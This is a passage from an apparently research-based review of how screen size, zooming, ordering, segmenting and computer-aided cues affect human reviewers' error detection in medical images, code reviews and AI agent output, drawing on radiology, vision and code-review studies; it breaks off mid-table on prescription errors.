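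Whether a 10-point difference is acceptable is a clinical judgement, not a statistical one. A hospital might accept it for a rough first look but not for a final reading. The overall comparison of how readers sorted the scans into four categories found no significant difference (p = 0.33), which shows how a broad test can hide a difference in the category that matters most.

The study also doesn't show which device produced more accurate readings. Salazar and colleagues had not yet established a reference diagnosis for the scans, so the 5.6-point shortfall on the tablet could reflect real lesions that readers overlooked or false alarms that they avoided. The original hospital readings offer some evidence in favour of the workstation. They put 67 of the 121 patients (55%) in the acute group, and the workstation figure was closer to this than the tablet figure, though both were lower. However,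 the hospital readings were routine work and may contain errors. The tablet readers also worked without controlled room lighting, which may explain part of the difference.

Showing that reviewers catch errors at similar rates on two displays takes a lot of data. If the catch rate is 80% on both, and the readings are independent, a researcher needs about 275 errors on each display for an 80% chance of ruling out a 10-point difference. Ruling out a 5-point difference takes about 1,100 on each. Having the same people read the same items on both displays reduces these numbers, but most tablet studies are far smaller.

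*Tablets as an Option for Telemedicine* (Can, Gebert and colleagues, 2022) compared an uncalibrated 12.9-inch tablet with a medical workstation. Six radiologists looked for aneurysms, bulges in the arteries of the brain, in 60 CT scans, first on one device and three months later on the other. Half of the scans contained at least one aneurysm. Catch rates ranged from 66% to 87.5% across devices and levels of experience, with no significant difference between the devices. However, each level of experience had only two readers, so each catch rate is based on about 60 readings, too few to rule out a 10-point drop on the tablet. The paper also cites an earlier experiment by Krupinski in which radiologists were significantly more accurate at finding lung nodules in 50 chest radiographs on a medical monitor than on a good commercial one.

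Phones shrink the image further, and the older studies of them are often too small to support firm conclusions. In one that Kufel and colleagues reviewed, readers using an early smartphone identified all nine cases of disease in the aorta, the body's main artery, but a true catch rate as low as 72% would still produce that result one time in 20. *The use of communication applications in orthopaedics* mentions a study in which most participants missed a hip fracture on a phone even after enlarging the image. That result alone doesn't show how many would have missed it on a large monitor.

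Jardim, da Silveira and colleagues (2026) report a larger and more recent comparison in *Diagnostic evaluation of the relationship between impacted mandibular third molars*. Four trainee oral surgeons judged from 121 panoramic dental X-rays whether the root of a wisdom tooth lay close to the canal that carries the nerve of the lower jaw. They viewed the images on a computer monitor and on their own phones, where they received them by WhatsApp. Accuracy was 86.5% on the monitor and 85.1% on the phones, and the researchers concluded that the two were comparable.

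The overall accuracy figure mixes misses with false alarms. The false-alarm rate was 24% on both devices, but the catch rate was significantly lower on the phones, at 94.2% compared with 97.5% on the monitor (p = 0.013). Discrimination fell from a d′ of about 2.7 on the monitor to about 2.3 on the phones, and because the false-alarm rate hardly changed, the phone users had not simply become more cautious. In 239 readings where the root was close to the canal, Jardim and colleagues counted 6 misses on the monitor and 14 on the phones. The examiners missed the same 6 on both devices and another 8 only on the phones.

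## Zooming and scrolling through more than fits on the screen

Much of what reviewers check doesn't fit on a screen. A report can run to dozens of screens, an agent can take hundreds of steps, and some digital mammograms (X-rays of the breast) have more than 5,000 pixels in each direction, according to *Human Factors and Human-Computer Considerations in Teleradiology and Telepathology*. Reviewers therefore have to choose which parts to look at as well as judge them, and when they zoom in to see detail, they see less of the whole.

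A mammogram of 5,000 by 5,000 pixels doesn't fit on an office monitor of 1,920 by 1,080 at full detail. If the software shrinks the image to fit the screen's height, each screen pixel represents about 21 image pixels. A speck of calcium 0.3 mm across, which spans six pixels on a detector with 50-micron pixels, then spans just over one screen pixel. At full detail the speck spans six screen pixels, but only 8% of the image fits on the screen, and the reader needs 15 screenfuls to see all of it. Magnifying an image k times leaves 1/k² of the previous view on the screen, so a fourfold zoom hides 15/16 of it.

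### The keyhole effect

David Woods, who studied how people run nuclear power plants from computer displays, compared seeing only a small part of the available information at once to looking through a keyhole. Older control rooms had walls of dials and lamps, and an operator could notice a change out of the corner of an eye and turn towards it. Computers let operators call up hundreds of displays but see only a few at once, so they can't notice a warning on a display that nobody has opened.

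Woods and William Elm described people as lost in such a system when they do not know where they are in it, how its parts relate, or where to look next. In Woods's account, this happens because each new screen replaces the last. The viewer has to remember the old screen and work out how the new one relates to it, which takes attention away from the judgement. People also learn to avoid this effort by using a few familiar displays and leaving the rest unopened.

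Woods used the term "visual momentum" for how easily a viewer can reorient after moving to a new display. He borrowed the idea from film, where editors cut between shots so that viewers can follow. His remedies included an overview that stays visible, landmarks that recur across screens, and some overlap between successive views. All three could help a reviewer who jumps from step 140 of an agent's log to step 12 to check a price. Woods worked largely from case studies, which suggest why people miss things when they can see only part of the material at a time, but don't measure how often this happens. The best source of figures is research on stacks of medical images.

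### Small targets in a stack of images

In *Under-exploration of Three-Dimensional Images Leads to Search Errors for Small Salient Targets* (2021), Lago, Jonnalagadda and colleagues compared searches of single images ("2D") with searches of scrollable stacks of images ("3D"). People who easily found a small target in a single image often missed it in a stack, but they didn't have this trouble with a larger target.

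A companion paper, *Foveated Model Observers for Visual Search in 3D Medical Images* (Lago, Abbey and Eckstein, 2020), describes the task. Seven students each searched 400 single images and 400 stacks of 100 slices, all filled with cloudy grey noise. Half of the trials contained a target, either a sharp-edged speck about 0.13 degrees across, simulating a speck of calcium, or a soft blob about 0.55 degrees across, simulating a tumour. The students scrolled freely, had no time limit, and learned after each answer whether they had been right.

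When there was a target, the single image was always the slice through its middle, so viewers did not have to find the right slice themselves. Comparing the two conditions therefore measures how much having to find that slice hurts their performance, with the same target at the same contrast.

Human searchers were less accurate at finding the small target in stacks than in single images, even though the stacks contained no less information. Lago, Jonnalagadda and colleagues calculated the accuracy of an "ideal observer", a mathematical procedure that makes the best possible use of every pixel. It was more accurate with stacks than with single images because a stack shows the target in several slices. A neural network that searched artificial breast scans also did better with stacks.

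People who knew where to look could also see the speck. In another experiment in the companion paper, six students did 150 trials with the possible location marked and the stack opened at the right slice, and 150 in which they had to search. The stack sharply reduced detection of the speck when they had to search, but not when the location was marked.

The remaining explanation is how visible the target is in peripheral vision. Lago and colleagues had the seven searchers stare at a cross while an image appeared for half a second, over 4,000 trials each, and measured how detection declined with the target's distance from the point of gaze. It declined much faster for the speck than for the blob. A computer model with the same loss of sharpness, which moved a simulated eye and scrolled through slices, reproduced the pattern of the searchers' results, including the kinds of errors. Standard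 models, in which vision is equally good everywhere, did not reproduce this pattern.

A searcher who relies on peripheral vision will therefore miss specks, though they can find blobs. Looking directly at everything in a stack of 100 slices would take about 11 minutes if the searcher treated each slice separately. Each slice spanned roughly 22 by 18 degrees, so if one fixation covers a circle of 2.5 degrees' radius, a slice takes about 20 fixations even without overlap. The whole stack would take about 2,000, at three per second.

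Radiologists have similarly little time to inspect each image. Klein's thesis from the same laboratory, *Understanding and Mitigating Search Errors in 3D Volumetric Images*, considers breast tomosynthesis, a kind of mammography that produces 50 to 90 slices per scan. Reading a scan takes two to three minutes on average and a typical fixation lasts 250 to 350 milliseconds, so a radiologist can make at most about 14 fixations per slice. For a 90-slice scan read in two minutes with 350-millisecond fixations, the number falls to about four.

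Lago, Jonnalagadda and colleagues repeated the comparison with twelve radiologists, who also missed small targets at a high rate in stacks. *Convolutional Neural Network Model Observers Discount Signal-like Anatomical Structures During Search* (Jonnalagadda, Barufaldi and colleagues, 2024) gives more detail on what appear to be the same readings. The scans showed computer-generated breasts in 64 slices. Each radiologist judged 28 stacks and 28 single slices, half of which had no target. The targets were either calcium specks 0.3 mm wide or masses averaging 7 mm.

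The radiologists were significantly less accurate at finding specks in stacks than in single slices (p < 0.001). The neural network's area under the ROC curve was about 0.01 higher in stacks for both specks and masses. The network was significantly more accurate than the radiologists in stacks but not in single slices. Each radiologist saw only seven stacks that contained a speck, so these results are based on few cases per person.

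The single slices in this experiment had no overlapping tissue and always came from the right depth, whereas a real flat mammogram squeezes the whole breast into one picture, where overlapping tissue can hide tumours. The results therefore don't justify a return to flat mammograms. Jonnalagadda and colleagues also warn against reading them that way, and Klein cites evidence that tomosynthesis improves early detection of cancer.

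### The effect of searching longer

When Lago, Jonnalagadda and colleagues told searchers to extend their search, misses of the small target fell by 75%, and false alarms did not increase. The extra searching therefore made searchers better at telling targets from non-targets, not just more willing to report a target. For example, if a searcher with a 10% false-alarm rate went from missing 40% of targets to missing 10%, their d′, a measure of this ability, would rise from about 1.5 to about 2.6.

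This is the best evidence that many of the original misses came from stopping too early. But the instruction worked in a laboratory where half of the trials contained a target and the participants had nothing else to do. A reviewer who checks many correct items in a row, with more waiting in the queue, may not keep searching longer all day.

Abbey, Lago and Eckstein (2021), in *Comparative observer effects in 2D and 3D localization tasks*, found a case in which using stacks of image slices did little to hinder people's ability to find targets. Five people looked for small and large spheres in noise, 500 times in each condition. They needed about the same contrast to find a sphere in a stack as in a single slice, with an average difference of 10.5%, and this held for small spheres too. But their median response time was about nine times as long in stacks.

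Two features of that task probably protected them. Every image contained a target, so nobody could give up and answer "absent". The search region was also only about 6 degrees wide at a typical viewing distance, so far less of it fell in peripheral vision than in the other experiment. The risk of missing small targets seems to come more from combining a large search area with the freedom to stop looking than from scrolling itself.

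Abbey and colleagues also worked out which parts of an image influenced people's answers. In stacks, people relied almost entirely on the target's central slice, although the target also appeared in the neighbouring slices. People who scroll may be poor at combining weak evidence from several screens, even when they have looked at all of them.

### How much searchers think they have covered

People searching an image stack can overestimate how much of it they have covered, so they may not realize they need to keep looking. Lago, Jonnalagadda and colleagues asked searchers to estimate their coverage and compared the estimates with the eye-tracking record. According to *Three-Dimensional Disadvantage*, UC Santa Barbara's account of the study, people searching stacks had covered about half of the search area but reported covering as much as 80% or more. Klein adds that they covered roughly twice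 as much in single images and that their estimates for those were close to accurate.

The researchers used a circle with a radius of 2.5 degrees as the useful field of view for both targets. That circle may be too large for the speck, which quickly became harder to see away from the point of gaze. If so, searchers effectively covered even less.

Klein tested one explanation for why people stop too early. Six students took a test of how far from their point of gaze they could detect each target, and then judged how far out they believed they could detect it. This gave a measured and a perceived field of view for each person and target. The students then searched single images and stacks while Klein tracked their eyes.

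When Klein calculated coverage with the measured fields, it differed between the small and the large target. With the perceived fields, it was about the same for both, so the students seem to have stopped once they felt they had seen a certain share. In the stacks, they reached that share after looking across the height and width of the picture about as fully as they would in a single image, but much of the depth remained unexplored.

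The sample was only six people, and matching percentages don't prove that anyone keeps such a tally. But the explanation accounts for both the early stopping and the inflated estimates, and other research supports its claim about peripheral vision. In *Observers overestimate how much they see across the visual field*, participants indicated how far into the periphery they thought they could identify faces, objects, colours and scenes. Tests on a 180-degree display then showed that they had drastically overestimated this range.

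Reviewers also search single images incompletely. *Presenting segmented images in a rapid serial visual presentation stream* cites estimates that radiologists inspect only about half of a mammogram before deciding that it contains no lesion, and that 24 to 36% of missed lesions lie in areas they did not search. These figures suggest that the areas radiologists skip usually contain no lesions.

An overview can help guide the eyes. VIU Lab (2021), the research group's own website, describes an experiment in which Klein gave searchers a flat picture computed from the whole stack, along with the stack itself. Searchers missed fewer small targets and took less time because the picture led their eyes to suspicious places. This is close to Woods's remedy of a permanent overview. It can work only if the target shows up in the overview, as a bright speck may. A wrong number on a page shrunk to a thumbnail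 will not show up.

### Drillers and scanners

Drew, Võ and colleagues tracked the eyes of 24 radiologists searching chest CT scans for lung nodules, and described two main strategies for moving through the slices in *Scanners and Drillers* (2013). "Drillers" kept their gaze within one region of the lung while scrolling quickly through the slices, then repeated this in another region. "Scanners" scrolled slowly, moving their eyes across each whole slice before going to the next. The drillers found more nodules, covered more of the lung and made fewer search errors.

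These radiologists chose their own strategy, and the choice was associated with clinical experience. More experienced readers might prefer drilling and also find more nodules however they scroll, so the result doesn't establish that radiologists should learn to drill. It may also be specific to targets such as lung nodules, which seem to flash into view during scrolling.

In *Evaluation of search strategies for microcalcifications and masses in 3D images*, Eckstein, Lago and Abbey (2018) tested whether a search strategy causes better performance by assigning readers a strategy and monitoring their gaze to make sure they followed it. They also kept the share of the stack covered by the useful field of view about equal across strategies. Scanning led to significantly better detection of small simulated calcium specks but took five times as long. For larger simulated masses, the strategy made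 little difference.

Scanning took much longer, so its benefit could have come from the extra time rather than from where people looked. Zhang and Eckstein (2026), in *When to Drill and When to Scan*, addressed this by counting fixations. Software scrolled the stack for twelve observers, who followed one strategy or the other. They reported where they thought the target was after their 21st fixation and again after their 80th. Drilling was better for the larger target after 21 fixations, and scanning was better for the smaller target after 80 (p < 0.0001 for both).

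Zhang and Eckstein also built a model that selects the eye movements and scrolling that find the target most accurately, given human limits on peripheral vision. It mostly drilled for the larger target and alternated between drilling and scanning for the smaller one. So drilling may have the advantage that Drew and colleagues observed in their task but still be a poor strategy for another. A reviewer looking for a blank image in a stack of generated ones can probably flick through it with a steady gaze, but needs to stop and move their eyes to check the small print in each image.

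### Magnification in pathology

Pathologists, who diagnose disease from thin slices of tissue, also have to zoom. A digital slide is many thousands of pixels wide, and the software usually shows the whole slide first so the reader can zoom in on anything suspicious. *Human Factors and Human-Computer Considerations in Teleradiology and Telepathology* describes an eye-tracking study of cytologists, who examine individual cells. The cytologists viewed about 65% of the slide at low magnification and concentrated on increasingly specific details as they zoomed in.

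This is efficient if the low-magnification view shows where to zoom. A large tumour will usually change the colour or texture of the tissue enough to attract attention. A few abnormal cells may not, in which case the reader never magnifies them. That would fit the results from the lymph node slides described earlier, where about two thirds of the missed cancers were search errors.

The same review warns that accuracy may suffer when readers do not use zoom, which is plausible for targets that disappear in the reduced view. The size of the loss can't be estimated from the cytologists' eye movements, because all the cytologists could zoom. A direct test would give comparable readers the same slides and the same time limit, but let only half of them zoom. The time limit matters because zooming takes time that a reader could spend on other areas, so readers without zoom might even do better on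 large targets.

The review also suggests that software could zoom and pan to the most relevant areas automatically. Readers would have less navigating to do, but the software would determine what they see. If it did not flag an abnormality as relevant, they might never see that abnormality at a readable size.

### Opening a fifth of a long log

The effect of reading only part of a text log is easy to calculate. Suppose an agent has taken 300 steps, one of them faulty, and the reviewer's screen shows 15 at a time, so the log fills 20 screens. A reviewer who opens four of them, with no clue to where the fault is, has a 20% chance of having the faulty step on screen. If the reviewer notices 80% of the faults that appear, the chance of catching this one is 16%. Reading those four screens perfectly would raise it only to 20%, whereas opening four more with the same care would double it to 32%.

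The chances are better if the fault shows up in several places, for instance because the agent copied a wrong price into later steps. With the evidence on two different screens, the chance that the reviewer opens at least one of them is:

1 − (16/20 × 15/19) = 37%

If a reviewer opens four of 20 screens at random and a mistake appears on three of the 20, the chance of opening at least one that shows it is 51%. The reviewer still has to recognise that something is wrong from the one instance on screen. If the mistake is a contradiction between two steps on different screens, the reviewer usually needs to see both, and the chance of opening both screens is only 4/20 × 3/19, or about 3%.

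Reviewers rarely choose screens at random. A reviewer who always reads the first two and last two screens will see every fault in the first 30 and last 30 steps, but none in the 240 between them. Adding a second reviewer with the same habit doesn't help. If the second reviewer opens four different screens, the chance that the faulty step appears on someone's screen rises to 40%. Klein found a similar benefit when groups searched image stacks, provided that a member who had looked at the target could overrule the majority.

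An overview improves a reviewer's chance of seeing a fault when it directs them to the right screens. If a list of step titles places the fault among the four most suspicious screens half of the time, a reviewer who reads only four screens has a 50% chance of seeing it instead of 20%. If the faulty step has a reassuring title, the same list can lower the chance below 20%.

Partial coverage also limits what a reviewer can conclude from finding nothing. Suppose that 30% of such logs contain one faulty step and the rest contain none. A reviewer who opens four screens at random, and would have caught any fault on them, should still put the chance of a fault at:

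(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7) = 26%

The review has lowered the chance by only four percentage points. A reviewer who wrongly believed they had covered 80% of the log would get 8% from the same calculation, and might approve work they would otherwise have checked further.

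## Showing items side by side, in turn or in pieces

Reviewers who have all the material and enough time to look at it can still miss an error because of how the display arranges it. Software can show two pictures next to each other or alternate them in one place, and it can list the same files in any order. Arrangement matters a great deal when reviewers have to compare two versions of something, such as a photograph before and after an AI tool edited it.

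### Changes that people fail to see

People usually notice a visual change because it creates a brief motion signal that draws their attention. When something hides that signal, they can miss even a large change, a failure psychologists call change blindness. Rensink, O'Regan and Clark (1997), in *To See or Not to See*, produced it by alternating two versions of a photograph in which one object moved, changed colour or disappeared. Each picture appeared for 240 milliseconds, followed by a grey blank of 80 milliseconds, and each version appeared twice before the other replaced it. Ten people in each experiment watched until they could say what was changing.

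Without the blanks, viewers needed 1.4 alternations on average (0.9 seconds) to find a change. With the blanks, they needed 7.3 alternations (4.7 seconds) for objects that other people had tended to mention when describing the scene, and 17.1 alternations (10.9 seconds) for objects that nobody had mentioned. Some changes took more than 80 alternations. The changes to unmentioned objects covered about 20% more area on average, so smaller size does not explain why they took longer to find.

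Rensink and colleagues also ruled out two simpler explanations. Showing each picture for 560 milliseconds without interruption hardly helped, so the viewers had not lacked time to take it in. Naming the changed object beforehand helped a great deal, which means the flicker had not made the objects hard to see. The researchers concluded that people can compare two views only at the places they are attending to, because the new view overwrites their memory of everything else.

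An eye movement can hide a change just as a blank screen between two images can, because it blurs the image on the retina. A web page that goes white while it reloads probably has a similar effect on someone checking what an AI model has changed.

People also miss changes on working displays, even with few objects to watch. In *Verification of the Change Blindness Phenomenon While Managing Critical Events*, DiVita, Obermayer and colleagues (2004) asked participants to pick out which of eight objects had changed on a naval combat display. Participants needed two or more selections on nearly a third of the trials. On 15%, they made three wrong selections and then did no better than guessing. Guessing from the start would require a second selection on seven trials out of eight, so participants usually noticed the change, but when they missed it, they often had no idea where it was.

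Interruptions make changes even harder to notice. Durlach, a psychologist at the US Army Research Institute, found that detection fell below 50% when an icon changed just as the viewer finished another task. Durlach proposed a tool that lists whatever changed during the interruption.

Changes that happen at the same time compete for attention. In *Detection of icon appearance and disappearance on a digital situation awareness display*, people monitoring a military map noticed a change 79.6% of the time when it happened alone and 69.3% when two others accompanied it. They noticed all three only 37% of the time, close to the 33% expected if they noticed each one independently (0.693³). They also noticed icons appearing more often than icons disappearing. A reviewer watching a document update on screen may likewise notice a paragraph the AI added but overlook one it deleted.

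### Toggling between two versions

In the version of Rensink's experiment without blanks, two aligned pictures alternated in the same place, and viewers found the change in under a second. Switching between images like this, called toggling, produces a motion signal where they differ. Side-by-side viewing doesn't, so the viewer has to look at a detail in one picture, remember it, find the same place in the other and compare.

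Toggling works best when the two pictures match everywhere except at the change. Mammograms of the same breast taken a year or more apart don't match this closely because the breast's position and shape differ each time, so much of the image seems to move. Drew and colleagues tested whether toggling still helps in *Image toggling saves time in mammography* (2016). Twenty-three radiologists read ten cases, half by toggling between the new and earlier images and half with the images side by side. Toggling saved about six seconds per case. Accuracy was about 5% higher with toggling, but the difference was not statistically reliable in such a small sample, so the experiment doesn't show that toggling helps radiologists catch more cancers.

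For AI output, toggling should work well with a generated picture in which the tool altered one region, or with two screenshots of a form that has a fixed layout. But an AI image editor may also redraw the whole picture slightly, and toggling would then reveal dozens of harmless differences along with the one that matters. Toggling works badly with revised text, because a sentence inserted near the top of a page pushes down everything below it. Every later line then jumps when the reviewer toggles, and a changed number near the bottom no longer stands out. Programmers instead use a "diff", which matches up the unchanged lines and marks the lines that the author added or deleted.

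### Cutting a scene into pieces

Toggling lets people compare two images without moving their eyes back and forth. Rapid serial visual presentation reduces eye movements when someone searches a single image. Software cuts the image into segments and shows them one after another at the same spot, so every part appears at the centre of the viewer's gaze. Diaz and colleagues tested this method in five experiments, reported in *Presenting segmented images in a rapid serial visual presentation stream* (2025). In their main comparisons, viewers had the same total time with the segments as with the whole image.

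In the first experiment, students looked for the one C with its gap on the left among 24 coloured Cs and reported its colour. They saw either the whole array for 3.6 seconds or its 24 segments for 150 milliseconds each. Their hit rate was 62.95% with the whole array and 69.55% with the segments (p = .024). Every array contained a target in one of four colours, so some hits must have been guesses. If students who missed the target guessed at random, they found it about 51% of the time in the whole array and 59% in the segments.

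The other experiments used crowded "Where's Waldo?" drawings, in which the reader looks for one small character. Waldo was present half the time. Students saw the whole drawing for 2.4 seconds, or 16 segments of it for 150 milliseconds each, and then said whether he was there. Three experiments included both displays. The last column of the table gives d′, calculated from the average rates with the usual formula.

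| Experiment | Display | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | d′ from these rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Whole drawing | 49.6% | 10.5% | 1.24 |
| 2 | Segments | 65.2% | 16.5% | 1.36 |
| 4 | Whole drawing | 68.0% | 6.5% | 1.98 |
| 4 | Segments | 78.0% | 13.3% | 1.88 |
| 5 | Whole drawing | 51.8% | 8.8% | 1.40 |
| 5 | Segments | 70.0% | 14.3% | 1.59 |

Showing drawings in segments rather than whole raised the catch rate every time, but it also raised the false-alarm rate, so part of the gain came from a looser criterion. In Experiment 2, the catch rate rose by 16 percentage points. The looser criterion alone would have raised it to about 61%, so better discrimination accounts for only about 4 of those points.

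Diaz and colleagues report a more favourable result for Experiment 2. They calculated d′ for each student and averaged the values, which gave 1.05 for whole drawings and 1.40 for segments, a significant difference (p = .014). Averaging individual values is the usual method, but the result depends on how researchers correct for students with no false alarms. In Experiment 4, the advantage of segments in hits minus false alarms was not significant, and d′ calculated from the average rates was slightly lower for segments. Showing drawings in segments clearly makes people readier to report a target. It probably also improves discrimination under time pressure, though by an uncertain amount.

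### Why segments might help

One possible explanation is that a small segment removes the clutter around the target. In Experiment 3, Diaz and colleagues showed the segments either on a plain background or in front of another crowded drawing. Catch rates were almost the same, at 68.1% and 66.8%. This is evidence against clutter as the main cause, but it is not decisive, because students could easily ignore the background drawing. It never contained Waldo and stayed still throughout the trial, and a thick red border separated it from the segment.

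Diaz and colleagues favour eye movements as the explanation. They estimate that a viewer loses 15 to 25% of the search time because each saccade interrupts vision for 40 to 50 milliseconds. A viewer of the whole drawing may also look at some places twice and others not at all.

They tested this in Experiment 4 by showing each segment in its original place on the screen, left to right and row by row, so students had to follow it with their eyes. The catch rate dropped to 50.7%, well below the rate for whole drawings, and false alarms rose to 18.3%. In Experiment 5, they added a pause before each new segment, with a cross marking where it would appear. The catch rate was 69.7% with the pause and 48.1% without it. Students could evidently cope with moving their eyes, as long as they did not have to do it while the segment was visible.

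With the pauses, however, each segment took 550 milliseconds, so a drawing took nearly 9 seconds instead of 2.4. Diaz and colleagues did not track eye movements, so their account of what viewers of the whole drawings did with their time is an inference.

More time might help as much as segmenting does. In a pilot study, 12 people searched whole images and could decide when to stop. They took 4.2 seconds on average and found 88% of the targets. Few reviewers of AI output have a limit as strict as 2.4 seconds per screen. The participants were also students who searched for only four or five minutes per display. Real reviews last longer, and errors are often rarer. An expert can also use the layout of a whole image to decide where to look, and segmenting removes that guidance.

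Radiologists can use software that plays the slices of a breast scan as an automatic loop. *Investigation of viewing procedures for interpretation of breast tomosynthesis image volumes* compared loops at three speeds with free scrolling and found no significant difference in detection. The best speed may depend on the target. With the images upright, readers found more masses in the fast loop than in the slow one (79% vs. 64%) but fewer calcium clusters (61% vs. 68%). Letting readers scroll freely after the loop raised the overall detection rate by 3 to 5 percentage points, with slightly more false alarms. A review tool that shows AI outputs in a stream should therefore let the reviewer stop and go back.

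### The order of files in a code review

The best evidence on how the order of text affects reviewers comes from code review, in which programmers check a colleague's changes before adding them to a shared program. The colleague submits the changes as a "pull request", and the common tools list the changed files alphabetically.

In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) examined 219,476 pull requests and found that files later in the list received fewer comments, even after allowing for the number of changed lines and whether a file contained only tests. Because the files were listed alphabetically rather than randomly, the later ones may have received fewer comments because they had fewer faults, so the researchers also ran an experiment.

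In the experiment, 106 participants reviewed a code change spanning five short files, two of which each contained a seeded error. The participants did not know about the errors. In one file, the documentation listed a discount for customers at membership levels 2 to 4, but the code left out level 2. In the other, a missing "break" instruction caused the calculation of British shipping costs to continue into the next rule, which doubled the charge. Fregnan and colleagues renamed the files so that one error came first in the list and the other last, and they reversed the positions for about half of the participants.

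| Seeded error | Caught when its file came first | Caught when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| Missing discount level | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing "break" | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

For the discount error, the catch rate was 25 percentage points lower in the last file, a drop of about two fifths. The odds of detection (catches divided by misses) were 64% lower.

The difference for the missing "break" was not significant (p = .346), but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −10 to +28 points, so position might matter as much for that error as for the other one, or not at all.

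The first file was visible on participants' screens for 8.6 minutes on average and the last file for 6.1. The difference fits the idea that reviewers give less attention to what comes later, although participants may not have been reading a file the whole time it was visible. Yet over 70% of participants said that position had not affected whether they found the errors.

Evidence from project histories is weaker. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) studied 330,343 pull requests and counted a file as having a missed bug if the next pull request that changed it included a bug fix to that file. The share rose from 56.7% for files in first position to 61.5% for files in thirtieth position, but the correlation with position was only 0.022. The measure is crude because a later fix may concern a bug that the reviewer had no chance to see, and the sample includes only files that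 somebody changed again. This noise could make a real effect of order look very small. There could also appear to be an effect where there is none if riskier files tend to have names late in the alphabet.

The number of files had a clearer effect on attention. Rahman and colleagues estimate that the odds of any one file receiving a comment fall by 8.7% with each additional file in a pull request. Ten more files would cut the odds by about 60% (0.913¹⁰ = 0.40). This matters for AI-written code because an agent can quickly change many files. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) finds that agents' pull requests differ from human ones in both how much code they change and how the changes are spread, and suggests using the number of files as an early sign of how much there is to review.

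### Better orders than the alphabet

In an earlier survey of 1,355 developers by Rahman and colleagues, only 10.2% thought alphabetical order was the best way to arrange files for review. But reviewers don't agree on a replacement. According to *Breaking the Alphabet* (2026), some want the largest changes first, some the smallest, and others prefer the order in which the author wrote the code or want the most critical files at the top. *Not One to Rule Them All* (2025) looked for signs on GitHub that reviewers already follow their own orders, such as starting with the largest change.

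Another AI can choose the order in which reviewers see AI-written code. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) describes Spotlight, a system that divides a diff into regions, ranks them by the severity of the possible problem and shows the top few. It prioritizes correctness, security and performance over style. The evaluation compared Spotlight's output with reviewers' comments on past AI-assisted changes. This measures how well Spotlight matches what reviewers noticed, but not whether it would lead them to errors they missed, because nobody commented on those.

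If reviewers pay less attention to whatever comes last, reordering the files changes which errors they miss but may not reduce the total. Suppose reviewers catch 61% of errors in the first file and 36% in the last, as with the discount error, and a ranking puts the faulty file in one of those two places. If the ranking puts it first 80% of the time, reviewers catch 56% of the errors. They catch 48.5% with a random order, and 43.5% if the ranking puts the faulty file first only 30% of the time. An AI ranking is most likely to do harm if the reviewing model tends to overlook the same errors as the model that wrote the code.

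### Errors between two distant parts

Some errors are inconsistencies between parts of an output. A generated report might give the number of participants as 48 on page 2 and 84 on page 15. Each figure looks plausible by itself, so a reviewer who sees one page at a time can notice the error only by remembering the first number when they reach the second, even if every page is easy to read.

In the small example of the discount error, the documentation reads "2 to 4", and a few lines below, the code tests for a level above 2. A reviewer with both on screen can see that they conflict. If the display cut the file between them and showed the halves separately, each would look fine. The missing "break", by contrast, would still be visible in a segment of a few lines.

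The Waldo experiments could not reveal this weakness of segmenting, because Waldo always fitted inside one segment. Sixteen segments form 120 possible pairs, and a stream never shows any pair together. The experiment on file order does not test this weakness either, because Fregnan and colleagues deliberately avoided any connection between the two faulty files so that they could measure the effect of position alone.

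Memory seems to be the main obstacle. Fregnan and colleagues cite an experiment by Baum and colleagues in which programmers' working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind during a task, was associated with finding defects spread over several places, but only weakly with finding other defects. A display that makes reviewers remember more is therefore likely to make them miss more of the spread-out errors.

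Distance may matter even when all of the parts are on screen. In *Why 2D layout in 3D images matters*, Krauze, Delesa-Velina and colleagues (2023) showed 12 adults four circles on a display with real depth and asked which one was closer to them. The circles were otherwise identical, so viewers had to compare them to answer. They made more errors each time the researchers moved the circles farther from the centre, from 2 degrees up to 8. Part of this loss is specific to depth, which people judge poorly away from the point of gaze, so the size of the effect doesn't carry over to text. But spacing causes errors when viewers can't judge an item just by looking straight at it. Krauze and colleagues point out that, by contrast, people with normal colour vision and unlimited time wouldn't need the circles close together to find a red one among green ones.

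Splitting work into smaller pieces can therefore have a downside. In Rahman and colleagues' project data, more than 60% of files from pull requests of two or three files later needed bug fixes, compared with 35.1% of files from pull requests of ten. They suggest that very small changes may lack the context a reviewer needs. The drop at ten files is so steep that something else about those pull requests may explain it, but the result is still a reason not to assume that smaller changes are always safer.

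Putting related files next to each other helps with some of these errors, and 66% of the surveyed reviewers asked for grouping by dependency and an order they could customise. But however a list orders thirty files, only 29 of their 435 pairs are neighbours. For facts that have to agree, the display can instead gather every mention of the same quantity on one screen, where 48 and 84 would appear a line apart. The reviewer then depends on the software to find every mention, and any conflicting mention it misses stays as far from the others as before.

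## Marks, highlights and AI verdicts shown to the reviewer

As well as arranging material for a reviewer, software can point to the places where it detects a likely error. A cue is anything on the screen that directs the reviewer's attention or states a verdict, such as a box around part of an X-ray, a coloured sentence in a report, the word "normal" in the corner of an image, or a tick beside a requirement in an agent's log. Much of the evidence on cues comes from computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious areas of a medical image.

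Cues help reviewers find marked errors but can make them miss unmarked ones, because an area without a mark seems to have passed a check. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, describe an early measurement of the second effect by Alberdi and colleagues, in which one group read mammograms with computer-aided detection (CAD) marks and another read them without. When the software had failed to mark a cancer, readers without CAD recognised it 46% of the time and readers with CAD only 21%. The groups were made up of different people, so differences in skill may explain some of this gap.

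### A higher total and worse results for some people

Suppose an aid marks 80% of the errors in a set of documents. Reviewers catch 95% of the marked errors, and their catch rate on the unmarked ones falls from 60% to 30%. The total catch rate is:

0.80 × 95% + 0.20 × 30% = 76% + 6% = 82%

Reviewers caught 60% of the errors without the aid, and they catch far more overall with it. At these catch rates, the aid raises the total number of errors caught as long as it marks more than about 46% of them.

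Whether everyone benefits from the aid depends on which errors it fails to mark. Suppose a hospital uses an AI model to draft prescriptions, and 1,000 drafts contain a wrong dose, 800 for adults and 200 for children.

| | Adult errors caught (of 800) | Child errors caught (of 200) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 480 | 120 | 600 |
| Aid marks 80% of errors in each group | 656 | 164 | 820 |
| Aid marks all adult errors and no child errors | 760 | 60 | 820 |

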